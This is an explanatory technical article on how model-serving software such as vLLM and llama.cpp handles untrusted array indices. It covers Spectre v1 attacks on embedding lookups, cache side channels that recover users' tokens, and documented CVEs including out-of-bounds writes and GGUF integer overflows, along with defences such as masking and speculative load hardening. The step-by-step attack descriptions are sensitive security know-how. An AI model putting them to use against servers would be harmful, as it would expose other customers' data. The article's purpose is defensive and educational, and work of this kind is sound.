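# Software defences against untrusted array indices in machine-learning serving systems

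## What is an untrusted index, and why can a correct bounds check still leak?

A model server is a program that takes requests from a network, runs a machine-learning model on them and sends back the answers. Like most programs, it keeps its data in arrays, which are rows of equal-sized entries in memory, and it finds an entry by its position number, called the index. That number often comes from outside the program. An untrusted index is a number that an outsider supplies or influences and that the program uses to compute a memory address.

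The usual safeguard is a bounds check, which compares the index with the length of the array before the program uses it. If the programmer forgets the check, an outsider can make the server read or write memory unrelated to the request. In January 2018, researchers published a family of attacks called Spectre, which exploit a newer danger. Modern processors execute instructions early, based on predictions, and when a prediction is wrong they can read past the end of an array even if the check is correct. Processors offer no general fix, so the defence has to come from software, which can force the index into range with arithmetic (index masking), put harmless space after the array (padding), or move secrets out of the memory the vulnerable code can reach.

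### One lookup in an embedding table

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number. The model's first step with token number t is to fetch row t of its embedding table, a list of values that represents the token inside the model. Take a table with 128,256 rows, numbered from 0 to 128,255, and let each row hold 4,096 values of two bytes each. A row then occupies 8,192 bytes, the whole table a little over a gigabyte, and row t begins at this address:

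start of table + t × 8,192

The number t comes from a request. If the program doesn't check it and a request arrives with t = 130,000, the formula still yields an address, about 14 million bytes beyond the end of the table, and the program reads 8,192 bytes from there. This is an architectural out-of-bounds access, meaning one that the program really performs. If the program has no memory at that address, the server crashes and everyone else's requests fail too. If the address holds other data, such as another customer's text or an encryption key, the server uses those bytes as an embedding. An outsider who knows the layout of memory can choose t to reach a particular secret. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks* that for an array of single bytes, the index needed is the distance from the start of the array to the secret.

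The fix is to check that t is below 128,256 and refuse the request if it isn't. Programmers do forget such checks. According to *SpecFuzz* (2019), code of this kind without its check is a conventional buffer overflow, which memory-safety tools such as AddressSanitizer can detect.

### What the processor does while it waits for the check

When the code includes a bounds check, the compiler turns it into a conditional branch, an instruction after which execution continues in one of two places depending on a comparison. The processor needs the limit, 128,256, to make the comparison, and fetching it can take several hundred clock cycles if the server keeps it in main memory as a setting of the loaded model. Instead of waiting, the processor saves its registers, guesses which way the branch will go and carries on, which is called speculative execution. This saves time when the guess is right.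 If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores the registers. Processor designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the program never receives their results.

But the processor does not undo changes to the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in lines of typically 64 or 128 bytes. Reading from memory copies data into the cache, and a line loaded during a wrong guess stays there afterwards. Anyone who can time memory accesses can detect its presence.

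The example needs one addition to show how this leaks a secret. Suppose the server stores the embedding table compressed, so that each byte of a row is a code from 0 to 255, and the program looks up each code in a second array, the codebook, to get the values it stands for. Suppose also that each codebook entry fills one cache line. A Spectre v1 attack on this lookup would then run as follows.

1. The attacker sends many requests with valid token numbers. The check passes each time, and the branch predictor, the circuit that records how recent branches turned out, comes to predict that it will pass again. Ordinary customers help with this. Most programs are well-behaved, as *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) puts it, and so safety checks normally pass.
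2. The attacker sends one request with a t far out of range, at a moment when the limit is not in the cache. The processor starts fetching the limit and meanwhile predicts that the check will pass.
3. Still on that guess, the processor computes the address for the bad t and reads a byte k from beyond the table. That byte is the secret. The attack works best if k is already in the cache, so that it arrives before the limit does.
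4. The program's next instruction looks up entry k of the codebook. The processor runs this too, and the codebook line for k enters the cache.
5. The limit arrives, the comparison fails, and the processor discards the work and refuses the request, exactly as the programmer intended. The line for k remains in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 codebook entries. One comes back quickly, and its position is the value of k.

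The last step uses a side channel, an indirect observation that reveals data. If the attacker and victim share the memory, the attacker can flush its lines from the cache and later time how long each takes to reload, a technique called Flush+Reload. Without shared memory, the attacker can use Prime+Probe, which means filling part of the cache with their own data and later checking which parts the victim has pushed out. Kocher and colleagues describe a third way, in which the attacker calls the victim again with a valid index and times the whole call.

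Arm's *Addressing Spectre Variant 1 (CVE-2017-5753) in Software* (2018) contains the same account of training with in-range values followed by a single out-of-range one. The check in all this is correct, and it does its job by any ordinary standard. The trouble, as Carruth, in *Speculative Load Hardening*, explains it, is that a wrong prediction can run code on inputs that never reach that code in a correct execution. (Carruth, a Google engineer, was proposing a defence for the LLVM compiler.)

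Kocher and colleagues wrote a small victim program with a secret in its memory and read the secret out at about 10 kilobytes per second, using unoptimised code on a laptop-class Intel chip. On the same chip, the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the vulnerable reads. They found the flaw on three generations of Intel processor and on AMD's Ryzen, and initial tests also found it on Arm chips. They also wrote a JavaScript version that read private memory of the Chrome browser process it ran in. For that version, they had to adjust the code so that the array's length was in memory and not in a register, because otherwise the processor would have resolved the check too soon. None of these victims was a model server. The mechanism is general, but a purpose-built program with a planted secret is easier to attack than a busy serving engine.

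### The two parts of a disclosure gadget

A disclosure gadget is existing code that speculatively reads a secret and then leaves a measurable trace of it. Intel's guidance for developers divides it into two elements. First, the program reads an array or follows a pointer at a location that depends on the untrusted value. Then it does something, usually another read or write, at an address that depends on what it has just read. Code is vulnerable only if it contains both elements, which is why the added codebook matters.

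The plain embedding table in the earlier example has only the first element. The processor might well read a secret beyond the table's end, but it then uses the values only in multiplications and additions, and the memory addresses it accesses for these do not depend on the values. Code like this is called a half-Spectre gadget. The cache records which row the processor fetched, but the attacker chose that row and so learns nothing from it.

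Such code may still be unsafe, because the second element can be far from the first, in another function or source file, and can take many forms. In Intel's examples, a program tests one bit of the value and then updates one of two counters, or clears a stretch of memory whose length depends on the value, or decides whether to use the processor's vector unit, which takes measurable time to power up. Intel's test for a reviewer is whether any difference in behaviour could reveal some property of the value to an observer, which is hard to determine by reading code.

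Intel also notes that none of this matters in a program without secrets. A simple image viewer holds no secrets from its user, but a server that keeps many customers' conversations in one memory does.

### Why this was left to software

Repairing the processor was feasible for Meltdown, a flaw published alongside Spectre. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. The permissions on each page of memory already prohibited this, but the processor enforced them too late.

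Spectre v1 breaks no memory-permission rule because, as Kocher and colleagues stress, the speculative read touches only memory that the victim program could read anyway. The rule that t must stay below 128,256 exists only in a comparison, and nothing marks that comparison as different from the millions of others that end loops or choose between menu items. To be safe without help from the program, a processor would have to avoid speculating past any of them, or else track every value it reads speculatively and stop it from leaving a trace.

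Making a processor wait at every conditional branch would slow programs too much. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) describes running past these branches as the most important optimisation in high-performance processors. As a rough indication of the slowdown, *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 300% on a standard benchmark suite, meaning programs take about four times as long, when the compiler inserts fences, which are instructions that halt speculation, throughout the program.

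Tracking values is more promising, but Davoli and colleagues note that the several designs researchers have proposed often need extensive hardware changes, which has slowed their adoption. They propose a more modest change, a new instruction that holds back one chosen value until the processor has confirmed its guesses. In tests on a prototype processor, mostly with cryptographic code, its average overhead was less than 1%. Even if chipmakers adopted it, someone would still have to put the instruction in the right places in each program.

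In March 2018, Intel announced that software would continue to handle variant 1, while it would redesign parts of its processors to protect against Meltdown and Spectre v2 (statement reprinted in TechPowerUp, 2018). In Spectre v2, the processor guesses the wrong destination of a jump. The first redesigned chips would be the server processors code-named Cascade Lake. This division of labour between software and hardware still holds nearly eight years later. Intel's *Hardware Features and Behavior Related to Speculative Execution* (2026) lists hardware controls for indirect branches (jumps whose destination the program computes) and for speculation about data, but it refers developers to software techniques for out-of-bounds reads after a conditional branch.

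Linux also treats the two variants differently. The kernel documentation page *Spectre Side Channels* lists chips from Intel, AMD, IBM, Arm and Apple as vulnerable, and describes hardware mitigation for Spectre v2. For v1, kernel developers patch vulnerable code as they find it, with no guarantee that they have found it all.

Strictly, a "hardware fix" is a change to the processor's design or its microcode (the updatable control code inside the chip) that stops a leak without changes to each vulnerable program. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a table of flaws by processor, shows that the fix for a single flaw can depend on the chip and the form of attack. For Indirect Target Selection, a relative of Spectre v2, the Ice Lake generation of server chips needs a microcode update for one form of the attack and software for another, and is not affected by a third. The newer Granite Rapids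 chips are not affected by any of the three. A chip can have "hardware mitigations for Spectre" and still leave the lookup of row t as exposed as it was in 2018, so a buyer should ask which variants the mitigations cover.

### When the index itself is the secret

In the cases so far, an outsider chose the index, and the secret was the data it pointed to. The same table can also leak when the index itself is the secret.

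*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on people who run a language model on their own computer. It assumes that the victim has installed an innocent-looking application containing spyware. The spyware has no special privileges, but it can open the model file for reading, which lets it share the memory holding the embedding table with the victim's model. It then uses Flush+Reload to detect which rows become fast to read. If row t is fast, the victim's text contained token t. Because a language model feeds each token it produces back in as input, the attack exposes the answers as well as the questions. The raw traces are noisy and the input tokens arrive in scrambled order, so Gao and colleagues trained language models to clean up and reorder them. The recovered text differed from the original by an average edit distance of 5.2% for the model's output and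 17.3% for the user's input.

Here every index was in range, every read was one the program was meant to make, and the processor made no misprediction. The leak came from a secret-dependent index, which is an index computed from private data, so seeing which address the program touches reveals the data. Another secret-dependent index occurs at the end of the process, when the server uses a table to turn token numbers back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack on that table. The attack relies on Prime+Probe, a coarser technique, and several tokens can share one region of the cache, so the attacker has to work out which of them was used.

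The index t can be both untrusted and private. It is untrusted to the server's operator because a stranger sent it, and private to the stranger because it is part of their message. Masking helps only the operator. It forces an out-of-range t into range but leaves a valid t unchanged, so the spy learns as much as before.

Davoli and colleagues distinguish two security goals that correspond to this difference. Speculative sandboxing requires that a program never leak, through speculation, data it would not have read in a correct run. Constant-time programming, used in cryptography, requires that secrets never affect which addresses a program accesses or which branches it takes, and its speculative version applies the same rule to code the processor runs after a wrong guess. Defences against untrusted indices pursue the first goal. An embedding lookup that meets it can still fail the second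 if the index is secret, because the index determines which address the lookup reads.

### The parts of a serving system

Working out who could exploit these leaks requires knowing roughly how a serving system is built. A request first reaches the API front end, which checks its format and converts any text into token numbers. The scheduler then decides which requests run together in the next step and allocates memory to them. The heavy arithmetic runs on a GPU, a processor built to do many calculations at once, in small programs called GPU kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel).

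The GPU's memory holds two large things, the model's weights and the KV cache. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they include the embedding table. Gao and colleagues found that many programs for running models locally still do the embedding lookup on the CPU, which matters because the Spectre results described above all concern CPUs. The KV cache stores intermediate results of each conversation, called keys and values, so that the model need not recompute them for every new token. Engines commonly divide this cache into equal blocks and assign them as conversations grow, using a block table to list which blocks belong to which request.

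The host operating system runs underneath all this. In a cloud there is often also a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones for different tenants, the customers whose data must stay separate.

The block table can produce a bad index that a bounds check cannot catch. Suppose the KV cache has 10,000 blocks and one customer's request owns blocks 17, 52 and 903. If a bug or a forged value makes the engine read block 904 instead, the index is in range and the memory is valid, but the block holds someone else's conversation. The index passes the bounds check, masking leaves it unchanged, and padding after the last block does not help. Only an ownership check would help, but that is also a conditional branch. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Spectre v1 can affect any conditional check, despite the name "bounds check bypass", so a processor could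 in principle speculate past an ownership check just as it does past a bounds check.

### Four attackers

A remote API client can send requests, see the answers and measure how long they took. This attacker has the most direct influence over t, and would most obviously look for a missing bounds check. Speculative leaks are much harder to exploit remotely because the client can only measure time over the network. Researchers have extended Spectre v1 to work over networks, but the kernel documentation describes such attacks as difficult, slow and fragile, and rates the risk as low. That rating was not made specifically for model servers, though nothing in the mechanism suggests they would be easier to attack.

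An attacker who supplies a model file may never send a request, but can corrupt the limit used in the bounds check. The file contains numbers, such as table sizes and offsets, that the server uses to lay out memory. Suppose the file declares 200,000 rows but contains only 128,256. If the server uses the declared count without verifying it, the check compares t with the wrong limit, and an index of 130,000 passes.

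An attacker may also be a co-tenant, who runs code on the same CPU as the server, either in another process or in another virtual machine. A co-tenant can time the cache directly, as the last step of Spectre v1 requires. According to the kernel documentation, v1 attacks between processes or between virtual machines generally also require a way to pass values to the victim. A model server provides one by design, because anyone with an account can send it requests. A co-tenant who is also an API client can therefore send the index in a request and time the cache from their own code. Of the arrangements here, this is the closest to the published attacks. The operating system and the hypervisor are targets too, since both accept values from the programs and virtual machines that run on them.

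The fourth attacker is a co-tenant who runs their own kernels on the same GPU as the server. The weights and the KV cache are in that GPU's memory, so an out-of-bounds read could reach both if nothing else keeps the tenants apart. Architectural access is the first concern with this attacker. A measurement on an Intel laptop chip is not evidence that a GPU leaks in the same way.

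## Where do untrusted indices enter model-serving code?

Token ids are the most familiar untrusted indices that a model server receives, but a request can carry several others, and a model file carries many more. Two open-source programs, vLLM and llama.cpp, have had well-documented flaws involving such indices. vLLM is a serving engine that runs language models for many users at once. llama.cpp is a C and C++ program that runs models on ordinary computers and includes its own server. The CVE numbers below identify the flaws in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

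### What a client or a file can supply

Clients usually send text, which the tokenizer converts to token ids. The tokenizer produces only ids from its own vocabulary, so text input can produce a bad id only if the tokenizer and the model don't match. Many servers also accept a list of token ids directly, which lets the client choose every id.

A token-bias list pairs each token id with an amount by which to raise or lower that token's chance of appearing in the answer. The server keeps one score per token in an array and uses the token id as the index of the score to adjust. Without a check, this would be worse than the embedding lookup, because the client would choose both a memory address and the change made there.

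Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task. The operator loads them, and a request selects one by name or number. A name is safer because the server looks it up in a list and won't find one the client invented, whereas an invented number may be used directly in an address calculation.

Whoever made a model file chose the sizes and offsets in it, but the serving system's own scheduler normally assigns block numbers in the KV cache.

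| Entry point | Who controls it | What the number selects | Documented out-of-bounds flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ids | API client | A row of the embedding table | – |
| Token-bias list | API client | One token's score | – |
| Prompt embeddings | API client, if the operator enables them | A position in a tensor | CVE-2025-62164, CVE-2026-56340, CVE-2026-73557 |
| Context-shift parameters | API client | A range of tokens in the conversation | CVE-2026-21869 |
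| Adapter ids | API client, from those the operator loaded | An entry in the list of adapters | – |
| Offsets and sizes in model files | Whoever made the file | The size and position of arrays | CVE-2025-53630, CVE-2026-27940, CVE-2026-33298 and others |
| Sizes in saved conversation files | Anyone who can write to the server's save directory | The amount of data to restore | CVE-2026-43629 |

A dash means that none of the vulnerability records below concerns that entry point. It doesn't mean that every server checks it.

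### Sparse tensors in vLLM

A client that already has embeddings, for instance from an image encoder, can send them to vLLM instead of token ids. According to AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, the client sends a tensor (an array with any number of dimensions) with one row per token. If each row has 4,096 values, as in the embedding example, a three-token prompt is a 3 × 4,096 tensor.

PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM uses, can save a tensor in dense or sparse form. The dense form holds every value in order. The sparse form holds a declared shape and then only the values that aren't zero, each with its row and column. To convert sparse to dense, PyTorch's to_dense() function allocates an array of the declared shape and puts each value at this position, counting in values from the start:

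row × 4,096 + column

Every row and column number is therefore an untrusted index. At two bytes per value, the three-row array occupies 24,576 bytes. If an entry gives its row as 10, the code writes its value 81,920 bytes from the start of the array, 57,344 bytes past the end. If the row number is negative, the code writes to memory before the array. Because the sender chooses both the value and where it is written, this is potentially a write-what-where flaw.

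Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team discovered that vLLM accepted such tensors, a flaw now listed as CVE-2025-62164. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), reproduces the vulnerable code. The code decoded the tensor, checked that its values were in one of three permitted number formats, and called `to_dense()` without checking the indices. It used a loading mode that stops a file from running its own code but doesn't protect against bad indices.

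PyTorch can check sparse indices, but the check is off by default, so vLLM's developers had to enable it themselves. The 2025 advisory dates this default to PyTorch 2.8.0. A follow-up, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), dates it to about version 2.0 and gives performance as the reason.

The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Any user with access to the API could exploit it to crash the server and potentially to run code on it, though the advisory does not demonstrate code execution. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* calls the vulnerable path unauthenticated, yet its severity score assumes an attacker with some privileges, such as an ordinary account. Whether an attacker needs credentials depends on whether the operator requires an API key.

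### How vLLM came to check the indices

In version 0.11.1, vLLM's developers turned prompt embeddings off by default. CVE-2026-56340, published by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in June 2026, records that this change did not fix the root cause and that versions before 0.13.0 remained vulnerable with the feature on. NIST, which runs the database, scored this second record as a threat to availability only, while the 2025 score also included a full loss of confidentiality and integrity. Without a public exploit, it's hard to say which score is more accurate, but an attacker who can write outside an array can often do more than crash the program.

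vLLM 0.13.0 added the missing validation. The repaired code, shown in vLLM's documentation, keeps PyTorch's check on while it loads the tensor and calls to_dense(). The check raises an error if any index is negative or outside the declared shape.

This repair had a gap too, because the switch for PyTorch's check applies to the whole process. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) describes how a client could exploit that by sending several embeddings at once, which vLLM processes on parallel threads. Take two threads, A and B:

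1. Thread A records that the check is off and switches it on.
2. Thread B records that the check is on and leaves it on.
3. Thread A finishes and restores the setting it recorded, which is off.
4. Thread B, still in the middle of its work, converts its tensor without a check.

The gap existed from a pre-release of version 0.20.2 until version 0.26.0, again only on servers with the feature enabled. vLLM's current code closes it with a lock that lets only one thread use the check at a time.

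Even with a correct index check, a small request can force a large memory allocation, because the sender also declares the tensor's shape. In an example from vLLM's documentation, a 2.6-kilobyte message declares a tensor of 30,000 × 30,000 values, and to_dense() allocates 3.4 gigabytes for it even if every index is valid. Similarly, a few megabytes of compressed zeros can expand to many gigabytes as PyTorch loads them. The current code therefore computes the dense and decompressed sizes in advance and refuses the request if either exceeds a limit. NVIDIA's serving software has a similar limit, which NVIDIA's *prompt embeddings* gives as 10 megabytes after decoding.

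### A negative number in llama.cpp

A long conversation can fill the context, which is the fixed number of tokens a model can take into account. llama.cpp's server can then perform a context shift, in which it keeps the first n_keep tokens, discards the next n_discard tokens and moves the rest down to close the gap. The client can set n_discard in the request. In an older version of the code, reproduced in GitLink's *server : remove self-extend features (#9860)*, a value of 0 makes the server discard half of the tokens after the kept ones.

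With a context of 4,096 tokens, n_keep set to 1,000 and n_discard set to 500, the server removes positions 1,000 up to 1,500 and moves every later token down by 500, so the token at position 4,000 goes to position 3,500. If n_discard is −500, the same formula gives a range that starts at 1,000 and ends at 500. The server then moves tokens up by 500 instead of down, so the token at position 4,000 goes to position 4,500, beyond the end of the context.

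The server didn't check for negative values. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21869 Detail* (2026), the reversed range and negative offset cause deterministic out-of-bounds writes, which can crash the server or allow an attacker to run code on it. The context has to fill up first, but a client can fill it with a long prompt or a long answer. In the older code, a server with context shifting disabled returns an error before it reaches this calculation.

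The NVD entry is out of date and still lists the flaw as unfixed. In build 8908, llama.cpp's developers changed the server to replace a negative n_discard with 0 as it reads the request. Debian's *CVE-2026-21869* links instead to a much earlier change, in build 6890, and lists Debian's packages as fixed from build 7593. These accounts conflict, and the description of the build 8908 change names this CVE, so an operator should not rely on an older build. Debian's two current packages come from builds 8941 and 9071, so they include both changes.

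### Arithmetic in GGUF files

llama.cpp loads models from files in a format called GGUF. The header of a GGUF file declares how many tensors the file contains, and a short description of each tensor follows, with its name, dimensions and position. Before reading the descriptions, llama.cpp allocates an array to hold them. In the version examined in Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), each description took 88 bytes, so the program requested this much memory:

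number of tensors × 88

The program computed this product as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 after its highest value, 2^64 − 1. Suppose a file declares 209,622,091,746,699,451 tensors. The true product is 2^64 + 72, so the program gets 72 and allocates that many bytes, too few for even one description. It then starts writing descriptions as if it had room for all of them. Francesco Benvenuto of Talos, Cisco's security research group, concluded that an attacker could use this to run code on the victim's machine. Databricks reported the same flaw independently, and the developers released a patch the day Talos contacted them.

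Addition can overflow as well. A GGUF file stores each string after its length, and llama.cpp allocated that length plus one byte. As Databricks' *ggml gguf file format vulnerabilities* explains, a declared length of 2^64 − 1 makes that sum 0. The program then received the smallest block of memory the system allocates, but tried to copy the full declared length into it.

Similar flaws continued to appear after these repairs. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an overflow in the same parser that could lead to reads and writes outside an array. The blogger t1b4n3, in *CVE 2025 53630*, traced it to a running total of tensor sizes. The parser checked that each tensor's declared position matched the total so far, but the total itself could wrap around. The repair was incomplete. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an attacker could still make the program allocate too little memory and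 then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end. In OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), crafted dimensions got past the memory validation because they gave a computed size of 4 megabytes for a tensor that would need exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

Code that reads files the server itself saved can have the same weakness. When llama.cpp restored a conversation's KV cache from disk, it multiplied a count from the saved file without checking for overflow. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) rates this flaw 9.2 out of 10, although the attacker first needs write access to the directory with the saved files. Debian lists 22 resolved vulnerabilities for llama.cpp and 16 that are open or of undetermined status. Not all of them involve indices or sizes.

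A program can prevent the multiplication from overflowing by dividing the largest permitted size by 88 and refusing the file if the declared count is higher than the result. It can also compare the count with the size of the file. A 5-gigabyte file cannot contain descriptions of 200 quadrillion tensors, because each description takes up at least one byte.

Limits can also be too high to protect the server. Newer versions of the parser cap both the length of a text and the number of entries in a list at about a billion. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) notes that a list of texts could therefore, in theory, need about a billion gigabytes of memory. The parser also checks sizes against the number of bytes left in the file, which helps, but the advisory still lists memory exhaustion as a risk.

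### Why the server should refuse the request

An architectural out-of-bounds access happens because the program accepted an invalid index. Index masking replaces such an index with a valid one. In the vLLM case, it would change row 10 to one of the three existing rows. Memory would be safe, but the value would overwrite part of a different token's embedding, and the client would receive an answer to an altered prompt with no sign of a problem. Returning an error instead lets an honest client find the bug and gives an attacker nothing useful.

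In the GGUF case, the limit itself was wrong. The program treated its array as having room for 200 quadrillion descriptions, so every index up to that number counted as valid, and forcing the index into range wouldn't have helped. Validation therefore has to cover the declared counts and shapes as well as the indices, and it has to happen before the program uses those numbers to allocate memory.

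llama.cpp's developers chose replacement for n_discard. This is defensible because 0 already had a sensible meaning, and a client who sends −500 gets the default behaviour. No such default exists for a token id or a row number. Even for n_discard, an error would be more informative.

PyTorch leaves its check off by default because validation takes some time. Skipping the check is hard to justify for a prompt, because the server has to read every index anyway to build the dense tensor, and running the model on the result takes far more work. A failed check should reject only the request that caused it. If it stops the whole process, an attacker can still shut out every other user with one message.

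### What safer languages and sanitizers add

In C and C++, the programmer has to write each bounds check, while memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python add the checks automatically. If the GGUF parser had been written in ordinary Rust, the multiplication might still have overflowed, but the program would have checked each index against the array's real length and stopped at the first invalid one. An attacker could have crashed the program but not corrupted its memory.

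A safe language protects only the code written in it. vLLM handles prompt embeddings in Python, but this code allowed an out-of-bounds write because it called PyTorch's to_dense(), which is implemented in C++. Most machine-learning software also uses a safe language to call fast native code, so indices need to be checked where they pass from the safe language to the native code.

A sanitizer adds checks to a C or C++ program so that developers can find mistakes during testing. AddressSanitizer surrounds each allocated piece of memory with forbidden zones and keeps a map in which one byte records the status of eight bytes of the program's memory. The program checks this map before each memory access and stops if the address is forbidden. Talos' report includes the output for the tensor-count flaw, where AddressSanitizer stopped llama.cpp at an 8-byte write outside the allocated array. But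 AddressSanitizer finds a flaw only if a test triggers it. It can also miss an index that is far enough out of range to skip the forbidden zone and land in another valid array.

The automatic checks added by Rust and AddressSanitizer don't stop Spectre v1, because they are conditional branches. The processor can predict that they will pass, just as it can with a check that a programmer wrote. Kocher and colleagues' attack on Chrome was written in JavaScript, a memory-safe language.

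Early validation may make speculation harder to exploit, because Spectre v1 works only while the check is unresolved. If a server validates a token id when the request arrives and uses it many thousands of instructions later, the processor has already finished the check. But other branches may be closer to the read, such as the one that ends a loop over the tokens. If the processor wrongly predicts that the loop will continue, it may read one entry past the end and use the value there as an index.

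### Could a remote client exploit speculation?

*NetSpectre* (Schwarz, Schwarzl and colleagues, 2018) showed that Spectre v1 can work without any attacker code on the victim's machine. The attacker sends requests that make the victim read a secret speculatively, then sends more requests and measures how long the replies take. The attack extracted 15 bits per hour using the cache, and 60 bits per hour using the time that the processor's vector unit takes to power up, which is one of the traces that Intel warns reviewers about. It worked on a local network and between virtual machines in Google's cloud.

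At 60 bits per hour, a remote attacker would need a little over four hours to read a 256-bit encryption key and about 11 days to read a 2,000-character page of a conversation. The server would probably have removed the conversation from memory long before then, so the attacker would do better to look for secrets that stay in one place, such as keys. Kocher and colleagues' local attack could read a 256-bit key in about three milliseconds.

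A later attack was faster but required running code on the target machine, which a client of a model API can't normally do. In *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues extracted 120 bits per hour from Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' JavaScript programs in one process. Their attack relied on a remote server only for timing.

Noise in response times also makes model servers harder to attack. A read from main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds longer than a read from the cache. Suppose that response times vary by about a millisecond, because of the network and because the scheduler groups requests with those of other users. This variation is 10,000 times as large as the difference the attacker is trying to measure. Averaging reduces random noise only by the square root of the number of measurements, so the attacker needs about 10,000², or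 100 million, measurements. At 1,000 requests per second, one bit takes 28 hours. If the variation were only 10 microseconds, 10,000 measurements would be enough, and one bit would take ten seconds. An attacker would therefore look for requests that the server answers without running the model, such as converting text to token ids, and would try to send them from a nearby machine.

These figures are illustrations rather than measurements. There is no well-known end-to-end Spectre v1 attack on a model server, remote or local, and the vLLM and llama.cpp vulnerabilities described above are all architectural. A remote attacker would have to overcome the noise and also find a disclosure gadget in the serving code that a request can reach.

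## How does masking an index work, and what does it cost?

Index masking works alongside the bounds check. The check rejects a request with t = 130,000. If the processor speculatively reads the table before the check finishes, the mask, which is branch-free arithmetic, keeps that read within the table.

### The Linux kernel's mask

On a 64-bit processor, the generic mask in the Linux kernel (2018) comes down to two lines:

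mask = ~(index | (size − 1 − index)) >> 63

safe index = index & mask

The symbol | (OR) combines two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever either has one, while & (AND) gives a 1 only where both do. The symbol ~ changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. The arithmetic shift >> 63 copies the top bit into all 64 positions. Only the top bit matters here, because in a signed number it is 1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise.

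For the embedding table with 128,256 rows, size − 1 is 128,255, and the mask works out as follows.

| t | 128,255 − t | Top bit of t | Top bit of the difference | Top bit after OR | Mask | Safe index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 127,755 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all ones | 500 |
| 130,000 | −1,745 | 0 | 1 | 1 | all zeros | 0 |
| −1 | 128,256 | 1 | 0 | 1 | all zeros | 0 |

With t = 500, neither t nor the difference is negative, so the top bit of their OR is 0. Inverting that bit gives 1, the shift copies the 1 across the mask, and t comes through unchanged. With t = 130,000, the difference is negative, so the mask is all zeros and the result is 0. The formula needs the OR for cases like t = −1, where the difference is not negative and only the top bit of t shows that the index is invalid.

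The last valid row, 128,255, gives a difference of 0 and is left unchanged. Row 128,256 gives −1 and becomes 0. For an empty array, the mask still returns 0, even though the array has no entry 0.

With masking, the processor in the Spectre v1 attack on the compressed table would read row 0 while it waits for the check. The codebook lookup still leaves a trace in the cache, but the trace depends on a row of the model that the attacker could have requested openly.

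### Why the processor has to wait for the mask

The processor can predict which way a branch will go, but not the result of arithmetic, so it must compute the masked index before it can work out the row's address and read the row. The masked index depends on both t and the size, a relationship called a data dependency. If the size is still on its way from main memory, the read waits for it, while instructions that don't need the row can continue.

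The argument fails on a processor that predicts the results of calculations or memory reads, as well as the direction of branches. Carruth's defence relies on the same principle, and he explicitly assumes that the processor does no such value prediction. He also assumes that x86 processors do not predict conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if a condition holds.

Arm adds a barrier to rule out that kind of guess. Its version uses an instruction called CSEL (conditional select), which picks one of two values, followed by CSDB (Consume Speculative Data Barrier):

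1. The program compares t with the limit.
2. It branches away if t is too high. The processor may guess this branch wrongly.
3. CSEL copies t into a spare register if t is below the limit, and otherwise copies 0.
4. CSDB ensures that the result of CSEL doesn't rest on a prediction of which value it would pick.
5. The program reads the row whose number is in the spare register.

Replacing an out-of-range index with 0 isn't always safe. Arm gives the example of code that subtracts 1 from the value it receives and uses the result as a mask. A 0 would become −1, whose bits are all ones, so the mask would block nothing. In a serving system, entry 0 of a list of active requests might belong to another customer. Arm's alternative is to mask the computed address instead of the index, so that an out-of-range index leads to address 0, where programs normally have no memory.

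### Masks, barriers and hardening by the compiler

Programmers place masks by hand, and each mask protects only one lookup. The kernel's formula takes about five simple instructions once the compiler has worked out size − 1. If each instruction takes one clock cycle, masking every token of a 10,000-token prompt takes 50,000 cycles, or about 17 microseconds at 3 gigahertz. This estimate leaves out any time a read spends waiting for the size, but in a loop over tokens, the size will almost always be in the cache after the first lookup.

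A speculation barrier is a blunter defence than masking. On Intel processors, the lfence instruction keeps later reads from starting until the processor has resolved the branches before it. On AMD processors, according to Carruth, it had no such effect unless the system first changed a processor setting. A programmer can put one lfence after a dangerous check, or the compiler can put one on both outcomes of every conditional branch. Carruth measured the compiler method on servers with Intel's Haswell processors. Google's suite of microbenchmarks (tiny programs that each test one operation) lost 74.8% of its speed, and a large, heavily tuned server program handled 62% fewer queries per second. A 74.8% loss of speed means about 300% more running time, which is the overhead that Davoli and colleagues cite.

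Speculative load hardening (SLH), the defence Carruth proposed, applies masks throughout a program so that programmers don't have to find the dangerous lookups. The compiler reserves a register as a misprediction flag. After each conditional branch, it adds a conditional move that tests the branch's condition again. If the processor predicted the branch correctly, the move does nothing. If it mispredicted, the move sets every bit of the flag to 1, and the flag stays that way through any further branches until the processor discards the work. The program can OR the flag into an address before reading from it, which makes the address invalid after a misprediction and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Alternatively, it can read the value first and then OR the flag into it, which sets every bit of the value to 1 after a misprediction. To carry the flag between functions, the compiler stores it in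 the top bits of the stack pointer, a register that every function already uses.

SLH needs no array size because the flag records any wrong guess, whatever the branch was testing. It also covers checks that an index mask can't express, such as an ownership check on KV-cache block 904. If the processor wrongly guessed that this check would pass, SLH would give it a useless address.

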